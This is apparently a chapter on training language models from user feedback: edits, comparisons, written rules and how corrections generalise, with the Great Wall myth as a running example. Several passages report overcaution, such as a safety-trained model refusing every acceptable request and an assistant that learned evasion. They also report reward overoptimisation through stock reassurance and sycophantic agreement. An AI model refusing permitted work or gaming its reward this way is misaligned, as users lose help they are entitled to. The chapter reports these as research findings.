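P(c) = exp(α × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(α × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The function ψ translates an option into behaviour with a score *r*, and α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. (Jeon and colleagues write β for α, but that β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In a comparison, the set contains the two answers shown, and ψ leaves them unchanged. With α at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

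When a person gives a correction, nobody has listed the options they chose from, so researchers have to assume a set. For someone who pushes a moving robot arm, Jeon and colleagues assume the set is all the pushes the person could have given. Each push stands for the robot's original path, bent smoothly through the new position. If the person provides a complete improved path, the set can contain just that path and the original, which makes the correction a comparison. If the person demonstrates the task from scratch, the set contains every path the robot could have taken.

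An edit to a chatbot's answer could fit any of these descriptions, and the choice affects what the model learns. Suppose the model writes "The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon" and the user changes "can" to "cannot". Give the original a score of 0 and the edited sentence 1. Suppose also that the user could have written a sentence more useful for their talk, with a score of 2. With α at 1, the formula predicts:

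| Assumed options | Original | One-word edit | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and edit | 27% | 73% | – |
| All three | 9% | 24% | 67% |

If the set of options contains only the original sentence and the edited one, the edit is evidence that the edited sentence is better than the original, but it implies nothing about the third sentence, which is better still. If the set contains all three, the edit is also evidence against the third sentence, because the user could have written it and didn't. But the user may have been in a hurry. If writing the third sentence takes enough effort to cancel out its 2-point advantage over the original, and the one-word edit takes only 0.2 points of effort, the edit becomes the most likely choice, at 53 per cent. The third sentence is still the best of the three, so a developer who ignores effort will mistake a quick fix for an ideal answer.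 Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a wrong guess about the set can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want.

A person who gives feedback in words chooses one remark from all those they could have made. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to train a reward model, which learns that the movement the user asked for is better than both the original and the movements that other remarks would have produced. In a chat, a user who complains only about a false premise probably found it a bigger problem than the tone.

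The formula also lets a developer combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if each piece is independent of the others once the score is known. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated tasks, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more informative later. Developers of dialogue systems usually follow the same order, fine-tuning on example answers before collecting comparisons.

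### Three ways to read an edit

User edits let researchers compare these interpretations on the same data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives three training objectives from records that contain a prompt *x*, the model's answer *y* and the user's edited version *y′*.

*Imitation* treats the edited version as an example answer. Training maximises the average of:

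log π(y′ | x)

*Preference* puts the edited version into the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the winner, and the original as the loser.

*Cost* treats the amount of editing as a penalty. The developer measures the distance between *y* and *y′*, trains a model *f* to predict that distance from the prompt and the original answer, and then minimises the average over the policy's own answers of:

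f(x, y) + β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The one-word edit has a different effect under each objective. Imitation makes all nine words of the corrected sentence more likely, including the eight that were already there. In the preference objective, the words "The Great Wall" cancel out because both sentences begin with them and the model gives them the same probability each time. Training therefore acts on the choice between "can" and "cannot" and on the words that follow. The cost objective records only that the user changed one word, and never uses the corrected sentence as a target.

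The objectives also differ when the user changes nothing. Imitation makes the untouched answer more likely, and the cost objective gives it a cost of zero. The preference objective provides no training signal, because the preferred and rejected answers are the same. The user may have left the answer untouched because it was good, because they missed a mistake, or because they gave up on it.

### What the theory predicts

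To compare the three objectives, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about users that they call the *balance equation*:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes *y* into *y′*, and π* is the policy that minimizes expected edit cost plus the KL penalty. If π* gives the "cannot" sentence ten times the probability of the "can" sentence, users must be ten times as likely to change "can" to "cannot" as the reverse. The winners and losers among edited pairs therefore fit the Bradley–Terry formula, with a lower expected edit cost in place of a higher score. This justifies using DPO even though a user wrote one answer by editing the other.

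In this theory, the best answer is the one that needs the least editing, after allowing for the KL penalty. If most users believe the story about the Moon, they will leave the false sentence alone and edit the true one, so π* will favour the false sentence.

Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least probability γ of turning any answer the model writes into the best possible one. As a result, edited answers are closer to the best policy than the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the original policy is 0.8 away from the best one, the edited answers are at most 0.4 away when γ is 0.5, and at most 0.72 away when γ is 0.1.

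The researchers then work out how many edits would be enough to bring each method within a chosen distance of the best policy's performance. For all three, halving that distance takes about four times as many edits. The other conditions differ:

- Imitation can stop short of the best policy however much data there is. The guaranteed limit on the remaining gap is proportional to (1 − γ) × *D*, where *D* is the distance between the reference model and the best policy. Imitation therefore works best when users finish the job or the model was already close.
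- The preference objective doesn't have this remaining gap. It does need edits that cover the differences between answers that matter.
- The cost objective doesn't need the balance equation. It is the best choice when the other two conditions fail, the cost is simple to predict and the reference model already gives good answers fairly often.

These results are upper bounds, so they don't show which method will do best on a particular set of edits. For the cost objective, the proof uses a cautious version of *f* that takes the highest prediction among the cost models consistent with the data. Misra and colleagues describe this as impractical to compute in general.

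### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks, writing emails and summarising articles. Both tasks came from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), which stored users' preferences as text. Each kind of article had a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters simulated the user and edited answers from a Llama model with 8 billion. A *strong* user edited each answer to satisfy every preference on the list, while a *weak* user picked only a few to satisfy each time.

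The researchers trained the Llama model on 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails, then tested it on 200 new requests per task, always with the strong user. The scores below are the average amount of editing divided by the length of the model's answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
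|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits came from the strong user. With the weak user's edits, DPO appeared to do better than imitation, but imitation's score varied by 0.19 between runs, more than the difference between the methods. When the researchers tested the same models with a Llama model playing the user, imitation scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. For emails, DPO did better with either user's edits.

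With the strong user's summaries, DPO alone made the model worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition before scoring. Adding imitation to DPO gave by far the best summaries, perhaps because the combination rewards complete answers as well as the difference between two answers.

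The last row of the table comes from a system that tries all three trained models and gradually favours the one whose answers users edit least. This system and training on both objectives together were never more than 0.16 behind the best method, while imitation fell as far as 0.58 behind and DPO 0.87. Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost objective because it was hard to implement, so its advantages remain theoretical.

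### When a small edit matters most

These experiments measured success by the amount of editing, which is reasonable when the hidden preferences are about style but is a poor measure of factual accuracy. Misra and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, and divided it by the length of the original.

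Changing "can" to "cannot" in "The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon" reverses the claim but alters only one word of nine, so the normalized edit distance is 0.11. If the model instead writes the true sentence, "The Great Wall cannot be seen from the Moon", and the user prefers "Lunar observers would never spot China's ancient barrier", the claim is much the same, but the two sentences share no words, so the distance is 1.

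A policy that minimises edit cost would greatly favour the false sentence. As with rewards, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential, here exp(−cost / β). With β at 0.1, this factor is a third for the false sentence and about 1 in 22,000 for the true one. If the reference model gave both sentences equal probability, the policy would be more than 7,000 times as likely to produce the false one.

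The preference objective avoids this distortion because it counts each edit as one win, however many words changed. But it doesn't distinguish an edit that fixed a serious falsehood from one that only changed the style. Jiang and colleagues describe a more precise form of training, in which developers give separate rewards to the words that changed. That would focus training on "cannot", but someone would still have to decide how large the reward should be.

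People don't always want the smallest change. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, human judges preferred a rewritten sentence to one without a rewrite in 83 per cent of the pairs on which they agreed. This is weak evidence, because the reported figures imply that there were only 12 such pairs, but it shows why a method that rewards minimal editing could penalise corrections people like.

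### Edits and comparisons on the same model

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, provides some of the best evidence from human editors. Annotators wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was, and a separate group used that feedback to edit the answer. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, which needed no edits, and those they had called unhelpful, which needed rewriting from scratch. This left 14,461 edited answers. Editing works best on answers that are already partly right, though people can still compare and rank two terrible ones.

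At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. Their edits made answers 122 characters shorter on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback made them 33 characters longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the editors' incentives played a part, because deleting text is easier than writing it.

Researchers trained one model to write feedback and another to edit answers. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described a clear fault. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model can predict most of an edited answer correctly just by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad ones and to unchanged copies, and used it for reinforcement learning. Training on these preferences stopped the copying that the model had learned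 from imitating corrections. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error.

Written feedback seemed to help most on hard requests. An editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 86.4 for the equivalent model that used it. The original answers scored 85.0, so editing without feedback did not improve them. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval, editing without feedback did better, at 67.4 against 64.4.

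For a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare answers from the same collection. They trained reward models on the comparisons, then used these models to train Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers had also tested with the feedback and editing models.

| Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B without changes | 8.29 | 62.4 |
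| Other models criticise and edit each answer | 9.07 | 74.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, English comparisons | 9.24 | 87.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, multilingual comparisons | 8.81 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning on edited answers from another model | 8.69 | 88.8 |

Reinforcement learning on comparisons in English produced a much larger gain on Arena-Hard than editing each answer did. This doesn't show that comparisons are better feedback, because reinforcement learning changed Llama's weights, while the editing system only revised its finished answers. Fine-tuning Llama on edited answers closed the gap on Arena-Hard, but not on MT-Bench. The edited answers came from a stronger starting model, and a reward model had picked the best of several edited versions, so this result depended on preferences as well as edits.

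The reward model trained on English comparisons also had trouble detecting small but important errors. One test pairs correct answers with wrong ones that may differ by a single word. The model chose correctly 84.6 per cent of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

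### A verdict or a solution

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested what a correction adds to a verdict on the same tasks. The verdict was an approval signal rather than a preference comparison, but both carry at most one bit. An AI agent handled 97 requests from a simulated bank customer, with four attempts at each. After each attempt, it wrote a lesson into a searchable memory, and its weights never changed. In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

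With Mistral Large as the agent, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the agent also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory had never solved. After a failure, a verdict let the agent record only what to avoid, while a correction gave it something to do instead.

Corrections had advantages here that they wouldn't have in ordinary use. They were always right, and the system identified where the agent's actions had differed from the correct ones. The agent then faced the same task again, so it could sometimes succeed by looking up the solution it had already seen. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, but they have released their data and test software.

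## How does feedback become a written rule?

A thumbs-down, a choice or an edit concerns one prompt, and the developer has to hope that the model will apply the lesson to others. A written rule states the lesson directly: "If a request rests on a false claim, say so, then help with what the person is trying to do." But a rule can't change a model's weights by itself, so the developer has to turn it into a reward to train on or put it in the prompt. Some developers start with rules and have people or models judge answers against them. Others start with feedback that people have already given and try to infer the rule behind it.

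### People judge whether an answer broke a rule

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a research chatbot trained on both preferences and rules. Participants read several answers to a question and picked the one they liked most. Their choices trained an ordinary reward model. DeepMind also wrote a short initial list of rules, including "don't make threatening statements" and rules about harmful advice and claiming to be a person. Participants tried to trick the chatbot into breaking these rules, and judged separately whether it had broken each one.

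The trainers' judgements trained a second reward model, which takes a rule and the conversation as input and estimates whether the chatbot broke the rule. Reinforcement learning then used the scores from both models. Asking about a specific rule makes feedback somewhat easier to interpret than general approval. For example, a lenient trainer and a strict one may disagree about how good an answer is but agree that the chatbot claimed to be human.

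After training, participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8 per cent of the time, compared with about three times as often for the original dialogue model. Sparrow searched the internet for evidence, and participants judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by that evidence 78 per cent of the time. DeepMind asked about plausibility and support because even experts find it hard to verify correctness. An answer could therefore meet both criteria by citing a web page that repeats the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

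### A model judges by written principles

People still had to apply Sparrow's rules, in more than 14,000 annotated conversations. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave that work to a model. They wanted to replace the human harmlessness labels that Anthropic had used to train its earlier assistant, which had learned to evade sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasion. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applied them in two stages.

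In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then showed the model a principle and asked it to criticise its answer. It replied that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it rewrote the answer to advise against it. The model criticised and revised its answer four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

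In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle from a second set of 16. The choosing model's probabilities became the training targets, so an answer it favoured by 60 to 40 counted as only slightly better. People still made all the comparisons for helpfulness, about 135,000 of them. The researchers trained a reward model on these and about 183,000 AI comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

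Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the instructions. In the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection to one that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless. Crowdworkers had produced the human labels earlier, without this instruction, so the comparison was between a model trained under the new priorities and one trained under the old ones.

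The assistant's success didn't depend on careful reasoning about the principles either. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the revisions more varied.

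With too much training, the assistant became harsh with some users and added stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling people that they were valued and cared for. This was overoptimisation, because such phrases raised the score without making the answers better. The researchers responded partly by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. If they had relied on human labels, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

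### A score made from narrow questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted OpenAI's staff to decide more of this themselves. They broke their policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses, or criticises the user's values. They also specified which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. For example, a brief, polite refusal was ideal for a request for advice on committing a crime but unacceptable for a harmless request.

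A language model acting as grader reads each answer and gives the probability, φ, that a statement is true of it. These probabilities are combined with the score, *r*, from a reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To set the weights, *w*, the researchers generate answers of known quality to the same prompt and reduce this loss for every pair:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

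The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each kind of request.

The rule about false premises could become two statements, one that the answer identifies the false claim and another that it supplies a true sentence for the user's talk. Suppose the reward model has learned from trainers who believe the story about the Moon, so it scores answer A, which repeats the claim, above answer B, which corrects it. A third answer, C, consists only of "That's a myth." With invented probabilities and weights of 3 and 1, the scores are:

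| Answer | Reward model | Identifies the false claim | Supplies a true sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repeats the claim) | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| B (corrects it and helps) | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| C (only contradicts) | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.4 |

B now ranks first and A last, although the reward model ranked A first. The rule has overridden the judgment of most trainers. It works only if the grader correctly judges that the wall isn't visible from the Moon, because a grader that made the same mistake as the trainers wouldn't mark the claim as false.

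The same two statements fail when a novelist asks for a line of dialogue in which an astronaut on the Moon gazes at the Great Wall. A good line satisfies neither statement. An answer that interrupts the story to explain the astronomy, then offers an accurate line instead, satisfies both and gains about 3.6 points, so training would teach the model to correct novelists rather than write the line they asked for.

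Mu and colleagues handle problems of this kind by sorting requests first. Their policy has categories for requests that resemble forbidden ones but deserve an answer, such as a request to classify hateful text rather than write it, and each category has its own rules. A developer could likewise create a category for fiction in which interrupting the story counts as a fault. Someone would still have to decide how to categorize less clear cases, such as a speech by a fictional explorer in a museum exhibit for children.

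### What the narrow questions achieved

The researchers compared three versions of a large model: one trained with helpfulness comparisons alone, one with human comparisons about safety added, and one with rule-based rewards added. Team members who knew the policy well then judged the answers without seeing which version each came from.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
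|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the rules struck a better balance, but the model trained on human comparisons was safer. It was also safer in an automated test on unsafe requests from real users, where 99.8 per cent of its answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0 per cent for the model trained with the rules. The evaluators applied their own policy, so their verdicts measure how closely each model followed that policy, not whether the policy was good.

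The human annotators also knew the policy and had detailed instructions, yet their first batch of data produced a model that refused every acceptable request in the test. The comparisons contained too few examples of needless refusals ranked low. In another experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues argue that instructions can lose information when developers convert them into comparisons, because the comparisons have to cover every instruction in the right proportions. Their method instead applies the rules directly during reinforcement learning.

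The method still needs some human labels, and the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. With those instructions, the largest grader judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of the time and the smallest 44 per cent. Models trained with weaker graders also refused more acceptable requests, so a clear rule gave poor results when the grader couldn't apply it.

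Sparrow's rules, Anthropic's principles and OpenAI's statements were each meant to apply to many prompts. The rubrics that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and other developers were using by 2026 can be more specific, because a model can write a new one for each prompt. A rubric for the novelist could score whether the line suits the astronaut, and a rubric for the talk could score whether the sentence is true. But nobody will read a separate rubric for each of 100,000 prompts, whereas a developer can read 16 principles. Written criteria can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In an experiment described in a later section, rubrics given to AI judges increased inappropriate agreement.

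### Finding a rule behind people's choices

Developers who already have comparisons can look for a rule that would have produced the same choices. The rubric-writing models described earlier learn this way, since they are rewarded when their criteria favour the answer an annotator chose.

Agreement with past choices is a weak test of a rule, because different rules can fit those choices almost equally well. Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons between an answer that corrects a false premise and one that goes along with it, and trainers chose the correction 73 times. The rule "prefer the answer that corrects the user" fits 73 choices. If corrections tend to be longer, "prefer the longer answer" might fit 72. To tell these rules apart, the developer needs comparisons in which the correction is the shorter answer.

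If 73 trainers had gone along with the user's error instead, "don't contradict the user" would fit their choices best, but it would still be a bad rule. A reward model trained on the same choices would pick up the same tendency, spread across billions of weights. When the tendency is written as a sentence, a developer can see it and reject it.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, infer rules about individual users from their feedback, conversations and choices. A model writes several hypotheses about what a user wants and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5. It writes a separate set for each stretch of the user's history, then compares the sets, merges hypotheses that agree and revises any that later evidence contradicts. The researchers found that updating one running list was less reliable, because early mistakes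 persisted and recent remarks displaced older preferences that were still valid.

They then trained the model with the hindsight method from an earlier section, in which a copy of the model that is given the user's next message acts as the teacher. Both teacher and student also received the written hypotheses. One test was to predict which flight a user would choose, based on up to 25 earlier interactions.

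| Model | No training, past interactions in the prompt | No training, hypotheses in the prompt | Trained on past interactions | Trained with hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 40.9% | 47.9% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.3% | 42.0% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 46.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Putting the hypotheses in the prompt helped all three models, but training the weights helped far more. After hindsight training, adding hypotheses raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. On this task, writing the preferences down was probably useful mainly because people could read them.

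### Turning edits into a stored description

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* proposed a framework called PRELUDE, which describes each user's preferences in words without changing the model's weights.

Its algorithm keeps a list of past requests, each with a description of what the user seemed to want. When a new request arrives, the system represents its text as a list of numbers, finds the most similar past requests and retrieves their descriptions. GPT-4 combines these into one description and writes an answer with it in the prompt. The user then edits the answer. If the edits are small, the system saves the description it just used. If they are large, GPT-4 compares the original and edited versions and writes a new description to explain the difference. The system skips this step after small edits because GPT-4 would tend to write that the user has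 no preferences.

A single edit usually has several explanations. If a user changes "can" to "cannot" in "The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon", GPT-4 might write that the user cares about accuracy, wants false premises corrected or wants this sentence to mention the Moon. Each explanation fits the edit, but only the first two would help with a later request about lightning. The system would also retrieve the description only if it identified that request as similar to the one about the wall.

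In tests with 200 documents for each task, the algorithm's output needed less editing overall than that of the methods the researchers compared it with, and its descriptions of the user's preferences often resembled the actual preferences, which the researchers had hidden from it. But another copy of GPT-4 simulated the user, and its preferences depended in a simple way on the type of document. For an email to a friend, they were always an informal tone and no closing line. A real person's preferences may change and may depend on things that never appear in the text.

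### Reading and deleting a rule

PRELUDE doesn't fine-tune a model for each user, because doing so for millions of people would be very expensive and could undo safety properties that the developer had tested for before release. A stored description of the user's preferences avoids both problems, and the user can read it. A user who no longer agrees with the line "wants false premises corrected" can delete it, and the next prompt won't contain it.

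A line in Anthropic's constitution was just as easy to read but much harder to withdraw. Anthropic used the principles to produce training data, so deleting one would not have changed the finished model until Anthropic retrained it. OpenAI could refit the weights of its rules in minutes, but it would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning before the model behaved differently. In Hwang and colleagues' method, deleting a hypothesis removes it from the prompt, but whatever the model learned from it during training would presumably remain in its weights.

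Readable rules have an advantage even when they act through the weights. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even if the developer publishes them. A short list of principles lets outsiders argue about what the developer was aiming for, though they can't learn from it how the model interprets each principle or how consistently it follows them.

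### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Many of Sparrow's rules and many of Anthropic's principles describe what a model should avoid. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should rely mainly on such rules. The argument is theoretical, with no new experiments, and rests on two claims about what people can specify.

No finite list could capture what makes one answer better than another. The right amount of detail depends on how much the reader knows, and it affects what counts as helpful, which in turn affects how short the answer should be. Choosing between two answers reduces all of this to a single choice, and a model trained on such choices may learn something simpler that correlates with them, such as agreeing with the user. Faults, by contrast, are separate and can be checked. An answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a factual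 error is still an error when someone else asks.

Cheng concludes that prohibitions accumulate in a way that preferences don't, because each new prohibition only removes possible answers. After enough of them, nearly everything the model can still say should be acceptable, even though nobody has described the best answer. As evidence, Cheng cites methods that learn mainly from bad examples, including one that only penalised wrong solutions to mathematics problems and matched standard reinforcement learning.

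The astronaut on the Moon is a counterexample to the claim about faults. Cheng's examples of prohibitions include one against contradicting established facts, but a story may need to contradict them. Refusing is also wrong for some requests and right for others, so OpenAI's researchers had to classify requests before applying their rules. Narrow questions do seem easier to check. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judged specific statements more accurately than they rated whole answers against a long policy. But some of those statements described desirable features, such as being helpful or containing an apology, so the finding supports asking narrow questions but not limiting them to faults.

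The claim about accumulation has a different problem, because an answer can break no rules and still be useless. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. OpenAI's early model had a perfect safety score, but it refused every acceptable request in the test. A ban on repeating false claims would exclude answer A to the Great Wall request. It would allow answer B, but also a bare "That's a myth", a refusal to help, and a true sentence that leaves out the Moon. Of these, only B both corrects the user and helps with the talk. A developer could add "don't be unhelpful", but deciding whether an answer breaks that rule requires the same judgement of quality that prohibitions were supposed to avoid.

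The mathematics result depends on which answers the model gives once its wrong ones become less likely. Penalties can be enough if the remaining answers are mostly correct, or if a program keeps checking new attempts and penalises each new mistake. A single stored thumbs-down may shift probability to another falsehood, as in the earlier example where a claim about space replaced the one about the Moon. Anthropic's constitution is also a poor example of learning from prohibitions alone, because one of its principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and the training also used human comparisons about helpfulness.

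Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to write as prohibitions, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency while people's preferences guide the rest. OpenAI had already made a roughly similar division by combining rule-based rewards for safety with a reward model for helpfulness. But the safety rules also had to reward the model for complying with acceptable requests.

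## How far does a correction reach beyond the answer it was given for?

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall can be seen from the Moon, and a trainer changes "can" to "cannot" in the model's answer. As in the earlier PRELUDE example, the edit has several possible explanations. The trainer might mean that this claim is wrong, that the model should challenge false premises, or that it should disagree with this user. The model would answer later questions differently depending on which of these it learned.

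| Later message | "This fact is wrong" | "Challenge false premises" | "Disagree with this user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else says the wall is visible from the Moon | Corrects it | Corrects it | Goes along with it |
| The same user says lightning never strikes the same place twice | Goes along with it | Corrects it | Disagrees |
| The same user says, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

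An example in which this user is right would rule out the third of these explanations, and one about lightning would help to separate the first two. A hundred more edits to the same sentence wouldn't distinguish between the explanations.

Training doesn't explicitly choose an explanation. It changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. If one small step of size η makes the edited answer y₁ to prompt x₁ more likely, its effect on another answer, y₂, to prompt x₂ is roughly:

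change in log π(y₂ | x₂) ≈ η × (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The product is positive when both answers depend on the weights in similar ways, and the second answer then becomes more likely too. When it is near zero, the correction has little effect on the second answer. How far a correction spreads therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on what the trainer wrote.

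Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how much the earlier training can matter. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on invented documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. In one set, the reason was a liking for affordable things, and in the other it was a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". The first copy came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The researchers call this a toy example, and the model learned from stated preferences rather than corrections, but the data was ambiguous in the same way as the edit.

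### Learning where feedback applies

Models often apply feedback too widely. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when the critiques are wrong. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied a milder form of the problem, in which the feedback is reasonable but the model applies it in the wrong places. For example, a model asked to keep work emails brief may shorten personal emails too.

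Their method, C3PO, starts from one sentence of feedback and builds three sets of prompts. For "be brief in work emails", they might include:

- *In scope:* "Tell my manager that the report will be late."
- *Near scope:* "Tell my grandmother about our holiday."
- *Out of scope:* "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model answers every prompt, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training combines three losses:

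loss = DPO loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

In the DPO term, the revised answer is the preferred one and the original is the rejected one. The other two terms train the model to reproduce its original answers, so the feedback changes those answers less.

Stephan and colleagues also work out the best policy for the DPO term alone. If π₋ is the original model and π₊ is the same model revising its answers with the feedback in view, the best policy is proportional to:

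π₊(y)^(1/β) × π₋(y)^(1 − 1/β)

Suppose the model writes a brief email 20 per cent of the time without the feedback and 80 per cent of the time with it. With β at 1, the best policy writes a brief email 80 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 98 per cent of the time, so training can change the model's behaviour more than the feedback itself would.

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100 pieces of feedback, half their own and half from GPT-4. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback than before, on a scale from −1 to 1. For near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, they measured the size of any change in either direction, so the ideal score was 0.

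| Method | Following feedback where it applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating revised answers, with original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt was the most effective method where the feedback applied, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback selectively. C3PO reduced that unwanted change by 70 per cent, but adherence to the feedback where it applied fell by 17 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 30 per cent, which doesn't match these averages. A stronger restraint, which made the model match its full original probabilities on other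 prompts, made it follow the feedback much less.

C3PO's task is easier when the feedback includes the context it applies to, as in the paper's example about emojis in emails to a boss. The change from "can" to "cannot" includes no context, so GPT-4 would have to infer which prompts the correction applies to.

### Sorting a message before training on it

A user's message may also combine a correction with a personal wish and a new request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SLIFT, in which the model splits each message into single points and classifies each point by comparing it with the user's original request.

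Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request *x*, and V(x; c) the valid answers that also satisfy point *c*. SLIFT has three categories:

- *Fix*, a requirement: V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer must satisfy the point.
- *Spec*, an optional refinement: V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. Some valid answers satisfy the point and others don't.
- *Null*, no update: the point is vague, irrelevant, in conflict with the request or a request for something else.

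A point is a requirement if leaving it out would make an answer incorrect or incomplete. Suppose the user replies, "You can't see the wall from the Moon. Compare its length with a motorway. And write me a poem about rice." The first point is a requirement, the motorway comparison is a refinement, and the poem request supports no update. The model is instructed not to treat a user's later mention of a point as evidence that the original request required it.

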